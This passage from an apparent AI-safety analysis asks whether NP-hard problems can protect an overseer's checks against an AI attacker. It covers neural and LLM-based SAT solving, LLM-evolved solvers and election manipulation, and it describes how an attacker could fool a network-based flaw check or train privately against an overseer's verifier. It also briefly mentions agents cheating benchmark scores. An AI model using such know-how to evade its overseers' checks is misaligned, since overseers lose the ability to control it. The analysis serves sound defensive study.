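NeuroSAT and QuerySAT trained on formulas with at most 256 variables, and both did clearly worse on formulas with 1,024, even though the same kind of generator produced them. The classical algorithms' performance changed much less. In routing, Ba and colleagues attribute much of the decline to narrow training data and suggest training on more varied maps. They also found that networks given the distances between cities as an explicit input do better on unfamiliar maps.

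A network can also fail on instances that are almost identical to its training data. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) searched for small changes that mislead a network but leave the correct answer known, using the network's gradients to find the most damaging ones. Suppose a formula has a solution in which a is true. Deleting b from the clause "a or b or c", or replacing it with "not b", leaves the clause true under that solution because a is still there. The formula still has a solution after any number of such changes.

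When NeuroSAT only had to decide whether a solution exists, it was right on 89 per cent of ordinary formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Deliberately chosen changes to 0.2 per cent of the entries in the clauses made it miss more than half of the formulas with solutions. With 5 per cent changed, it recognised fewer than a fifth of them. Random changes had little effect, which suggests that the network has specific weaknesses rather than a general sensitivity to noise. For a network that plans tours of 20 cities, adding five cities raised the average gap between its tours and the shortest ones above 2 per cent, roughly the gap for a simple insertion rule on unaltered maps.

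Geisler and colleagues then included altered formulas in NeuroSAT's training. This raised its accuracy under attack from 50 to 54 per cent across formulas with and without solutions, and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary formulas.

These weaknesses would hurt an overseer more than an attacker. Suppose an overseer encoded a design as a formula whose solutions represent flaws, then used a network like NeuroSAT to decide whether a solution exists. An attacker with a copy of the network could adjust the design until the network missed a flaw. An attacker that uses such a network to find solutions loses much less when the network fails, because the attacker can check each proposed solution and pass the remaining instances to an ordinary solver. An overseer might try to alter its instances to mislead the attacker's network, but it would need the network's weights to use Geisler and colleagues'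 method, and the attacker could retrain.

### Trained weights as advice

The experiments can't rule out that much more training would produce a network that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think it would not. Theorists study algorithms "with advice", which receive an extra string of bits along with their input. The string must be the same for all inputs of a given length, and its size must be polynomial in that length, but any amount of computation can go into producing it. A trained network fits this description, with its weights as the advice, no matter how long it was trained.

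In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that no advice of this kind lets a polynomial-time algorithm solve an NP-hard problem unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses. The hierarchy is a series of levels that allow harder and harder types of question. For a problem in NP, the question is whether there is a y that passes a quick check. The next level includes questions such as whether for every x there is a y so that the pair passes a quick check. Higher levels alternate "for every" and "there is" more times. Most complexity theorists believe that every level adds new problems. A collapse would mean that no new problems appear above some level.

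The proof shows how advice would let us swap the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose some advice string lets a fast algorithm decide, for every 3-SAT formula of a given size, whether it has a solution.

1. The same algorithm can then find solutions. It asks whether the formula still has a solution with the first variable set to true, fixes that variable accordingly and goes on to the next.
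2. Now take a statement of the form "for every x there is a y that passes the check". For each x, the search for y is a problem in NP, so we can write it as a 3-SAT formula.
3. The statement is therefore true exactly when there is an advice string A such that, for every x, the algorithm using A finds a y that passes. Bad advice can't make a false statement look true, because a wrong y fails the check.
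4. So every "for every, there is" question becomes a "there is, for every" question. With this swap, any longer chain of alternations shrinks to two, and the ladder stops at the second rung.

The theorem depends on the limit on the advice's length, because advice of exponential length could list the answers to all instances of a given size. Like P ≠ NP, the theorem concerns only the worst case, so a trained network could still solve nearly every instance an attacker meets.

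### Spreading the cost of training

Training can also save work on problems that are solvable anyway, because a regularity in the instance distribution has to be discovered only once. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, measured how many instances it takes to recover the energy used in training. If training costs D joules, and each instance costs $e_h$ joules with a heuristic and $e_n$ with the network, the network breaks even after

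$$N = \frac{D}{e_h - e_n}$$

instances. Both methods must give good enough solutions, which in Afifi's main examples means routes within 5 per cent of the best known.

For vehicle routing with 50 customers, training one network on a workstation took 4.62 million joules. The network then used 6.60 joules per problem, while HGS with a 10-second limit used 40.69, so the network made up for its training energy after about 135,000 problems. But when Afifi cut HGS to 10 iterations, it still met the 5 per cent requirement and used only 0.184 joules per problem, about a thirty-sixth of what the network used. Against this version, the network can never make up for its training energy. For 100 customers and a looser requirement of 10 per cent, one network used less energy per problem than the short HGS runs, but it would have to solve about 103 million problems to make up for its training energy.

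These figures cover only two small problem sizes and measure only the energy used by computers. An attacker may care more about elapsed time, and can train well before it meets the overseer. It may also lack a handwritten program as good as HGS. Researchers have worked on routing heuristics for decades, whereas nobody has written a heuristic for getting past a particular company's code review. The comparison with the best handwritten program would matter less there.

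### Who labels the examples?

A network that learns by imitating solved examples needs someone to solve those examples first. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that this limits which examples such a network can learn from. Their theorem assumes that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence that is quick to check. A solution is short evidence that a formula can be satisfied. If the assumption holds, no type of short evidence covers every formula that has no solution.

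Suppose a fast program uses coin flips to generate random formulas with correct labels, "has a solution" or "has none". Anyone who reruns the program with the same flips gets the same formula and label, so the flips are short evidence that the label is right. If the program could generate every formula without a solution, all of these formulas would have short evidence, contradicting the assumption that NP ≠ coNP. The program must therefore leave some of them out. By the same argument, labelling the formulas it does generate is in both NP and coNP, so under that assumption the task can't be NP-hard.

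That task may still be difficult. Factoring, stated as a series of yes-or-no questions, is also in both classes, and nobody has published a fast algorithm for it on ordinary computers. But the way examples are generated can make a task much easier than it looks. Yehuda and colleagues trained a network to decide whether one database query's results always include another's, which is an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and turned each into 99 more by edits that preserve the answer. The network was 94.2 per cent accurate on new pairs made in the same way, but much less accurate on pairs the researchers had drawn and labelled without such edits. It had apparently learned to exploit traces of the editing.

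An attacker may not mind the missing instances, because it only needs training data that resembles its target. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) presents a program that generates correctly labelled satisfiability formulas for a chosen target. The program is orders of magnitude faster because it doesn't run a solver, and graph neural networks trained on its output performed better. The program does not yet reproduce the communities of variables found in industrial formulas.

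The theorem also applies only to training with labels. Reinforcement learning and direct training on the objective need a way to score attempts, and problems in NP have a quick check that can do this. An attacker with a supply of realistic instances and a copy of the overseer's check can therefore train in private indefinitely. If only the overseer can run the check, each training attempt is a query that the overseer can count, limit or investigate.

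## What do language models add?

A language model can help an attacker with a hard problem by working through the instance in text, translating it for an existing solver, or writing a new solver. Most published tests cover the first method, which is the least useful to an attacker.

### Solving formulas in text

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. The main version turned each formula into a puzzle about ordering food, with dishes as variables and guests as clauses. A guest was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

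GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios of clauses to variables, but near the satisfiability threshold their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent. They also did better on formulas with many solutions, where a guess is more likely to work. At high ratios, a model can succeed without searching by treating a long formula as a sign that no solution exists.

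The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. It was more accurate near the threshold than the other four were on easy formulas. Its working resembled that of an old backtracking program, whereas GPT-4o never undid a choice. R1 still made mistakes because it sometimes stopped before trying every branch, missed a clause or lost track of which choices it had undone.

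In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 96.1 per cent of 960 random formulas, o1 solved 88.9 per cent and R1 81.3 per cent. But even the reasoning models did much worse on hard formulas with more than ten variables. A simple program can try all 1,024 settings of ten variables almost instantly.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve models, first on formulas with 75 variables. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so they were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more. Only GPT-5 gave this answer steadily less often as the ratio rose, though the decline was much more gradual than the actual drop in the share of satisfiable formulas.

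A fairer test paired each formula that had no solution with a slightly edited copy that had one. The edit might, for example, negate one variable in one clause. A model scored only if it judged both versions correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half of these formulas right but none of the pairs, and flipping a coin gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right with 25 variables but only 35 per cent with 50, where about four in five runs timed out. The correct answers used for scoring came from MiniSat, a solver that is many years old.

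Newer models can probably handle somewhat larger formulas. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logic proofs rather than 3-SAT. As the problems grew, accuracy collapsed for GPT-5 and o3 but fell only gently for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1.

The failures also don't follow the theory of hardness closely. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, built formulas from networks in which each link is a variable and each point requires an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Every link touches two points, so these numbers must add up to an even total. Verma chose requirements that make the total odd, so none of the formulas has a solution. Every resolution proof of this is exponentially long if the network is an expander, which has no bottlenecks, but short proofs exist if it is shaped like a ladder. With about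 60 variables, a standard solver hit a median of 5,550 conflicts on expanders and 117 on ladders, although the clause ratios were almost the same.

Verma then gave smaller formulas of both kinds to three language models. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on ladders and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. Renaming the variables and reordering the clauses of pigeonhole formulas, which doesn't change their logic, cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100 per cent to about 7 per cent. None of the three was a leading model, but an overseer still can't reliably predict which formulas a language model will get wrong from a proof that they are hard for solvers.

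### Translating for a solver

A model that can run code doesn't have to search in text at all. Take the leaderboard example from earlier, in which a developer wants model T to overtake A, B and C by training it on as few of three datasets as possible. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 for each dataset the developer uses and 0 otherwise. T starts 6 points behind A. Training on dataset 1 gives T 3 points and costs A 1, which closes the gap by 4, and each of the other datasets closes it by 3. The same reasoning for B and C gives three conditions:

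$$4x_1+3x_2+3x_3>6 \quad\text{(to beat A)}$$
$$4x_1+2x_2+3x_3>3 \quad\text{(to beat B)}$$
$$4x_1+3x_2+2x_3>1 \quad\text{(to beat C)}$$

An integer-programming solver then finds the smallest $x_1+x_2+x_3$ that meets all of these conditions, which is 2. The real BBH leaderboard would require 24 variables and 4,506 conditions. A model that tried to work through them in text would probably make mistakes, but it only has to write a short script that builds the conditions from the table of scores, and the solver does the NP-hard part. A correct translation therefore gives the attacker the benefit of decades of work on solvers, even if the model itself reasons badly about large formulas.

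*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest measurements of translation. Models wrote logical rules for answering questions, in a language whose solvers use many of the same techniques as SAT solvers. Three of the four leading models reached 100 per cent on CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple shapes, and between 92.7 and 95.3 per cent on CLEVRER, which uses videos of colliding objects. On GQA, which uses real photographs, GPT-5 reached only 41.8 per cent, and most of its failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones. These results show that models can often translate questions into formal rules, but they are only indirect evidence about translating an overseer's checks, which may be longer and less clearly defined.

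Zhang and colleagues point out that when a problem is translated into a formula, someone has to choose what to represent, confirm that the formula means what it should and find subtle mistakes. An attacker can tolerate many such mistakes because it can test the solver's answer on the original problem, in this case by recalculating the leaderboard. If the answer fails because the script left out a condition, the model can correct the script and try again. An overseer that translates the question "does this design contain a flaw?" has no similar test when the solver reports that there is no solution. The solver's proof applies only to the formula, and a mistranslated formula can lack a solution even though the design has a flaw.

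### Searching for programs

A model can also write a new heuristic, and automated search can improve it step by step.

1. Give the model the problem, a current program and that program's score.
2. Ask for a changed version.
3. Run the new version on sample instances, check its answers and work out its score.
4. Keep the best versions, discard the others and return to step 1.

The model's weights do not need to change. The search stores what it learns in the program, which can then run without the model. Mistakes do little harm as long as step 3 catches them.

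Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this loop to improve one short function inside a program that people had written. On bin packing, the NP-hard problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, it found rules that beat the standard simple ones. Language models could not write a competitive solver at that time. *AutoSAT* (2024) reports that models asked for a complete solver produced fewer than 1,000 tokens of code, while even EasySAT, a very small clause-learning solver, has more than 5,000. AutoSAT therefore had the models rewrite only selected heuristics inside a finished solver. The journal version (Sun et al.) reports that AutoSAT outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas and the much stronger solver Kissat on 4.

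In 2025 AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, extended the loop to whole files of up to a few hundred lines. Later that year, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to complete SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines. Its system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. Each new solver had to compile, pass 115 small tests and produce solutions or proofs that an independent program could check. It then ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, and the results guided the next cycle.

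The researchers tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 formulas, which the system had not used. The table compares the best evolved solver with the top two solvers from that year. The official counts come from Codel and colleagues, and Yu's group ran all three solvers on its own faster machines.

| Solver | Origin | Solved officially (of 400) | Solved in Yu's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION solver | Evolved by language models from five solvers | not entered | 347 |
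| AE-Kissat-MAB (first place) | Existing solver optimised with language models | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (second place) | Written by people | 321 | 331 |

The developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had used language models too, although Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners human-designed. Its advantage over Kissat-public came entirely from formulas that have a solution, the kind an attacker usually cares about. It solved 173 of these, while Kissat-public solved 163. Of the formulas without a solution, it solved 154 and Kissat-public solved 158. For 2026, the SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and made them ineligible for the regular prizes.

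### A new solver for each source

SATLUTION was meant to find one solver that would do well on everything, but an attacker needs only one that does well on its own target. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had coding agents write specialized solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas, each from a single kind of problem or generator. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received 80 per cent of a family's formulas, and the researchers kept the other 20 per cent for the final test. The agent had two hours of working time and no general internet access, and it could submit its solver for scoring up to ten times.

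They compared each specialist with whichever of the four competition winners from 2023 to 2026 had done best on the family's training formulas. The score was the average running time, with an unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. The specialist won on 121 of the 189 families. Its score was better by a factor of 12 on average, or 5 counting the time to check the answers. On 32 families it was more than 1,000 times better before checking. A general solver built from over a hundred prototype specialists also won what Green and colleagues call the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. This presumably means the ranking on formulas with solutions, since the overall winner of the main track combined Kissat and Satsuma.

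Many specialists identified the problem that the formula encoded and solved that problem instead. One family of formulas describes placing rooks on a chessboard. Its specialist detects the board in the list of clauses and proves that there is no solution by counting, because there are more rooks than the rows can hold. About 61 per cent of the specialists built a solution or proof directly from structure of this kind, and only 16 per cent relied on clause learning alone. The agents picked suitable algorithms from decades of published work and wrote fast code for them, but didn't invent new ones. Most specialists rejected formulas from other families without trying to solve them.

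The specialists did less well against existing methods in working software. Green and colleagues took formulas from five real systems, including circuit checkers and a tool that chooses compatible software packages, and tested the specialists on new inputs. The specialists beat the systems' own methods in two of the five. Some of the other systems use faster methods than a plain SAT solver. The specialists also spent time on proofs that the systems don't normally produce and that an attacker looking for a solution would not need.

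### Test formulas, inherited code and cost

A program search can produce a solver that does well only on the formulas used to score it. That doesn't mainly explain SATLUTION's results, since three of its evolved solvers beat the 2025 winner on formulas from a different year, solving 347, 345 and 344. Yu's group also withheld the competition's main score for the first 33 cycles, to discourage the agents from finding tricks that raised the score without improving the solver. Green and colleagues audited all of their runs for cheating and repeated the seven that broke the rules. Their agents' submitted solvers showed almost no overall bias towards the training formulas, with a median ratio of 1.01 between each solver's score on new formulas and its score on training formulas. However, about one in ten solvers scored over ten times better or worse on the new formulas.

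One failure shows how narrow a specialist can be. On a family of graph-colouring formulas, the specialist's score was 10,000 times worse than the best existing solver's. The test set included the family's only shuffled formula, with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had never seen one. Without that formula, the specialist's score was 14 times better than the existing solver's. Shuffling instances may still not protect an overseer, because specialists did well on many other families that included shuffled formulas. If the attacker can see that the overseer shuffles, it can include shuffled examples in its own tests.

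An attacker benefits from tuning closely to one source of formulas, because it can then prepare for exactly the instances it will meet. A benchmark, by contrast, is meant to measure performance on formulas that nobody has prepared for.

The share of the gain that belongs to the people who wrote the starting code is harder to determine. SATLUTION improved fastest in its first five to ten cycles, partly by combining the strengths of its five starting solvers. Later changes became so entangled that Yu's group could not measure what each contributed. The system also depended on rules written by the researchers. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Kissat comes from Armin Biere's group, and Biere received an award in 2026 because many competition winners were based on his open-source solvers, according to the University of Freiburg's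 *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*. Even Green's agents, which started without any code, relied on what GPT-5.6 Sol had learned from published solvers and papers.

People therefore deserve much of the credit, but this gives an overseer little protection, because the attacker can download the same solvers and use the same models. The human contribution matters more if the attacker's problem is unlike anything in the literature. These experiments can't show how well program search would do on such a problem, since SAT is one of the most thoroughly studied problems in computer science.

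The cost of this search has fallen quickly. Yu's group scored its solvers on 800 processor nodes, and each cycle took about an hour. Seventy runs through 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, come to at most about 4.4 years of processor time. In Green's experiment, a specialist cost $37 and took an hour and a half to write, on average. The first working version usually took 28 minutes, cost about $11, and was already 1.7 times better than the existing solvers. In simulations, writing a specialist saved time overall for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve. An attacker with a single instance should usually try existing solvers first, but if they fail, another attempt costs only about $37.

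### What the attacker can use

The neural networks in the previous section often lost to simple rules, and GPT-5 struggled with 50-variable problems when it reasoned in text. Neither weakness limits what an attacker can do, because a learned heuristic can be an ordinary program. Such a program doesn't drop clauses, can run on formulas far too long for a language model to read, and can be reused with almost no effort. An overseer that tests its hard problem only against neural networks, or against a model answering in text, will overestimate the problem's security. It should also give a coding agent a few hundred realistic instances and the best open-source solvers, and see what the agent builds.

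Program search still needs a way to score attempts, but it may need fewer attempts than training a network does. SATLUTION's 70 cycles amount to 28,000 scored runs, whereas a routing network such as POMO trains on millions of instances. If only the overseer can run the check that scores attempts, it would have fewer chances to notice the attack.

The specialist failed to beat the best existing solver on 68 of the 189 families. Success depended more on the family than on how much effort the agent had spent. Specialists gain mainly by recovering structure, so they would probably gain little on random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, which have almost no structure.

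## Did NP-hardness protect elections from manipulation?

Researchers have tested NP-hardness as a defence for longer in elections than anywhere else. In 1989, three researchers proposed that a voting rule could deter dishonest voters by making it too hard to find a false ballot that would benefit them. Others have looked for ways around that defence ever since. The attacker controls only its own ballot or those of a small coalition, so it is more limited than a developer who rigs a leaderboard by buying first places on whole datasets.

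### Profitable lies

Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, imagine a country that chooses between L, B and U by Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and last place. The honest rankings are:

- 104 voters: L, B, U
- 98 voters: B, L, U
- 7 voters: U, B, L

B wins with 307 points to L's 306. A supporter of L who moves B to last place takes a point from B and creates a tie. But if every supporter of L and B moves the other candidate to last place, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

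In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting rule can't remove this problem. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, as long as at least three candidates can win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or, for some set of honest rankings, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking, which researchers call a manipulation.

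Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences and asked how hard it is to find a ballot that achieves this. For many voting rules, it is easy. The voter ranks a favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking the favourite. If no candidate fits, no ballot can make the favourite win. This greedy method works against plurality (the candidate with the most first places wins), the Borda count and several rules based on head-to-head contests.

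It fails for second-order Copeland, a rule that chess federations have used. Under Copeland's method, a candidate's score is the number of rivals they beat head to head. The second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the rivals each candidate has beaten. Helping one candidate can therefore help everyone who beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a manipulation is NP-hard by turning a logical formula into an election.

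1. The voter's favourite is tied for first place with one "clause candidate" for each clause, so the tie-break decides the election.
2. Each clause candidate has beaten three "literal candidates", one for each alternative in its clause, and is three tie-break points behind the favourite.
3. The other voters are evenly split between "a" and "not a", and likewise for every other variable. The manipulator's ballot decides all of these contests.
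4. If all three of the literal candidates that a clause candidate has beaten win their contests, it gains three points and catches up with the favourite.
5. Count an alternative as true if its literal candidate loses. The favourite then wins outright exactly when every clause contains something true.

These elections are very unlike real ones. A formula with 30 variables and 40 clauses becomes an election with 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million voters, in which every head-to-head contest is tied or decided by two votes. Even this election isn't hard to manipulate, since a computer can try all $2^{30}$ settings of the variables. The formulas in the proof have only 4/3 clauses per variable, a ratio at which random formulas are easy to solve, so hard formulas must be specially built.

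Two years later, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president and which is also called instant runoff when it fills a single post. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice, until someone has a majority. Suppose 8 voters rank A > B > C, 6 rank B > A > C, and 6 rank C > B > A. You are the only other voter, and you prefer A. If B and C tie for last, C is eliminated. If you vote honestly, that tie occurs, C's votes pass to B, and B beats A by 12 to 9. If you put C first instead, B is eliminated and A beats C by 14 to 7. With many candidates, each elimination affects all the later ones, and working out whether any ballot you could cast would elect a given candidate is NP-hard.

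Bartholdi and colleagues would have preferred a proof that manipulation is reliably hard, but thought that complexity theory couldn't yet provide one. They replied to critics that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result, since it doesn't establish how many elections can be manipulated. But they conceded that "the existence of effective heuristics would weaken any practical import" of their proposal.

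### How often does a lie work?

Later theorists asked whether any reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate. In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) identified two properties that together make it easy for a coalition to work out how to vote. The first is that there are exactly two candidates the coalition can make win. The second, weak monotonicity, means roughly that a coalition can't hurt a candidate's chances against a rival by ranking the candidate first and the rival last. The coalition then only has to consider one obvious ballot for each of the two candidates. In simulations, a large share of manipulable elections under common rules had both properties. But as Faliszewski and Procaccia point out, the simulations covered only a few candidates and particular ways of generating votes.

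Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that both small and large coalitions have little to compute under rules that award points by position, such as the Borda count. If n people vote independently at random, the gap between the leading candidates is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ votes, or about 100 with 10,000 voters. A coalition of 5 can almost never close such a gap, while a coalition of 2,000 can almost always elect its favourite by ranking it first and spreading the other places evenly among the other candidates. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the result to a large class of rules that includes STV. Only coalitions of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ members might still face a hard problem.

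A third group of results concerns a single voter who lies at random. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan published a version in 2008. A later version, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011), covers every rule for three candidates. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covers four or more candidates, but only for neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes that restriction.

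All of these theorems assume that every voter's honest ranking is drawn independently, with all rankings equally likely. The rule's distance from being safe, ε, is the share of elections whose winner you would have to change to turn the rule into one of the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as a dictatorship. The table shows the guaranteed minimum probability that a random lie by a randomly chosen voter succeeds, where n is the number of voters, m is the number of candidates, and C and C′ are constants.

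| Candidates | Rules covered | Random lie | Probability of success is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | A new random ballot | $C\varepsilon^6/n$ |
| 3 | Neutral | A new random ballot | $C'\varepsilon^2/n$ |
| 4 or more | Neutral | Reorder four adjacent candidates | $\varepsilon^2/(10^9 n^4 m^{34})$ |
| 3 or more | All | Reorder four adjacent candidates | $\varepsilon^{15}/(10^{41} n^{68} m^{167})$ |

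A voter with three candidates has only six possible ballots and can try them all, so the bounds for three candidates don't make manipulation any easier to compute. The bounds for more candidates matter in theory because they shrink only polynomially as elections grow. Mossel and Rácz conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

However, these bounds are asymptotic, like the hardness results they were meant to undermine, and they guarantee almost nothing for elections of realistic size. With 100 voters, 10 candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound for neutral rules is $10^{-53}$ and the general bound is $10^{-359}$. Mossel and Rácz explain that their bound is not tight and that they cared only that it was polynomial. The real probabilities are probably far higher, but the theorems don't prove that.

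The search is easy in such an election. A voter with 10 candidates can reorder four neighbouring ones in at most 7 × 24 = 168 ways, and a computer can quickly test them all. The election is protected because a single voter can seldom change the result. Friedgut and colleagues note that, under plurality with $n$ voters, a given voter can manipulate at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of elections, which can be explained without complexity theory.

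### Where are the hard elections?

Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, measured how much computation it takes to manipulate an election. For STV, Walsh improved an existing algorithm that simulates the count round by round. The improved algorithm branches only when the manipulator's vote could change who is eliminated, and it stops as soon as it finds a ballot that elects the chosen candidate. Each data point came from 1,000 elections, with up to 128 candidates and 128 other voters. The table gives average times for votes drawn uniformly at random, measured on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor of the 2000s.

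| Candidates (and other voters) | Existing algorithm | Walsh's version |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 6,538 seconds | 177 seconds |

The existing algorithm's worst-case running time grows in proportion to $1.62^m$ for $m$ candidates, which exceeds $10^{26}$ when $m$ is 128. Walsh's measurements fitted growth of only about $1.008^m$ when the number of voters was fixed, but growth was much faster when candidates and voters increased together. Doubling both from 32 to 64 multiplied the number of search steps by 17, and doubling them again to 128 multiplied it by 165. NP-hardness might therefore protect STV elections with many hundreds of candidates. But when there were many candidates and many voters, the manipulator could almost never change the result anyway.

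Manipulations remained easy to find or rule out when votes were correlated or taken from real elections. Walsh generated some elections in which the second voter had a 50 per cent chance of copying the first, and others in which voters preferred candidates close to their own position on a line. Walsh also sampled real votes from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and from a university hiring committee. Walsh reached 128 candidates in the tests on real votes by adding copies of the original candidates, which weakens that evidence.

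Walsh studied coalitions under the veto rule, where each voter vetoes one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. A coalition never vetoes its favourite, so with three candidates it has to split its vetoes between the two rivals and leave each with at least as many as the favourite. When votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do, this problem is NP-hard because it contains PARTITION.

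Walsh tested elections with 36 to 196 other voters and weights drawn at random up to 256. The probability that a coalition of k members could elect its favourite closely followed

$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}\,e^{-k/\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 other voters, that gives 33 per cent for no coalition, 75 per cent for 10 members and 97 per cent for 30. The curve stays this gradual as elections grow, whereas the change from solvable to unsolvable in random 3-SAT becomes more abrupt as problems grow. Coalitions of about $\sqrt{n}$ members, the case the theorems had left open, were no harder than the others. A standard partitioning algorithm solved most instances without revising any choice.

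Walsh did build some hard instances. In these, all the other voters, with a total weight of V, veto the coalition's favourite, and the coalition's own weight is exactly 2V. The favourite can then win only if the coalition splits its weight exactly in half, and finding such a split is the PARTITION problem. The search effort rose rapidly once the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. For a coalition of 24, that means weights of up to about 17 million.

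One unpredictable voter is enough to ruin this construction. Suppose another voter, with weight r, vetoes a candidate at random. If that voter vetoes the favourite, each rival now needs V + r vetoes and the coalition doesn't have enough weight. If the voter vetoes a rival, the coalition has r more weight than it needs and no longer has to find an exact split. In Walsh's experiments, manipulation became easy once r was comparable to the coalition members' weights. Walsh also gives a rough argument that, with independent random votes, hard instances become exponentially rare as the coalition grows, so rare that even searching all $2^k$ splits would add little to the average running time.

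Walsh suggests that gradual transitions like this one may be typical of easy problems. But 2-SAT is easy and has a sharp threshold, so the shape of the transition seems a weak guide to difficulty, and the running times are better evidence.

### Borda's rule and its elimination versions

The Borda count is computationally easy for one voter to manipulate, but in 2011 two research groups proved that it is NP-hard for two voters who coordinate. Both rank their favourite first. With m candidates, each ballot then has m − 2 down to 0 points left, and the two voters have to distribute these without lifting any rival above the favourite. This is like packing items into boxes, where each rival is a box and its size is the number of points that rival can still receive.

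This hardness has almost no practical effect. In a simple greedy method, each manipulator in turn ranks the rivals from weakest to strongest. Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that this method needs at most one more manipulator than the best possible plan, so it is enough for an attacker who can recruit one extra voter. Walsh (2011) reports in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* that two greedy methods based on packing and scheduling did better, finding an optimal plan in the vast majority of randomly generated elections.

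Two related rules have resisted manipulation better. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's rule eliminates every candidate below the average Borda score in each round. Manipulating either rule is NP-hard, even for a single manipulator. Nina Narodytska, Walsh and Xia reported in 2011 that both rules were also often difficult to manipulate in experiments with several approximate methods. As with STV, a ballot that helps the manipulator's favourite in one round can hurt it in a later one, so greedy choices are less reliable. But the experiments tested only particular methods, and Walsh's search algorithm for STV had already shown that a better method can make a large difference.

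### Networks that learn to manipulate

All of this work assumes that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) dropped that assumption and used learned manipulation strategies instead of handwritten ones. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

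Each network represented one voter. Its input was how much that voter valued each candidate, together with one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- how many first places each candidate has
- the order of the candidates by first places
- who beats whom head to head
- who beats whom, and by how many votes
- who beats whom, with the margins ranked from smallest to largest
- who would win if everyone voted honestly.

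The network gave every possible ballot a probability and submitted the most probable one. Holliday and colleagues trained it on simulated elections in which they had already worked out the best ballots. They measured its average gain over honest voting as a share of the difference in value, to the voter, between their favourite and least favourite candidates. If a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a lie that makes the first candidate win instead of the second gains 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50 per cent. For comparison, they also calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator that sees every ballot.

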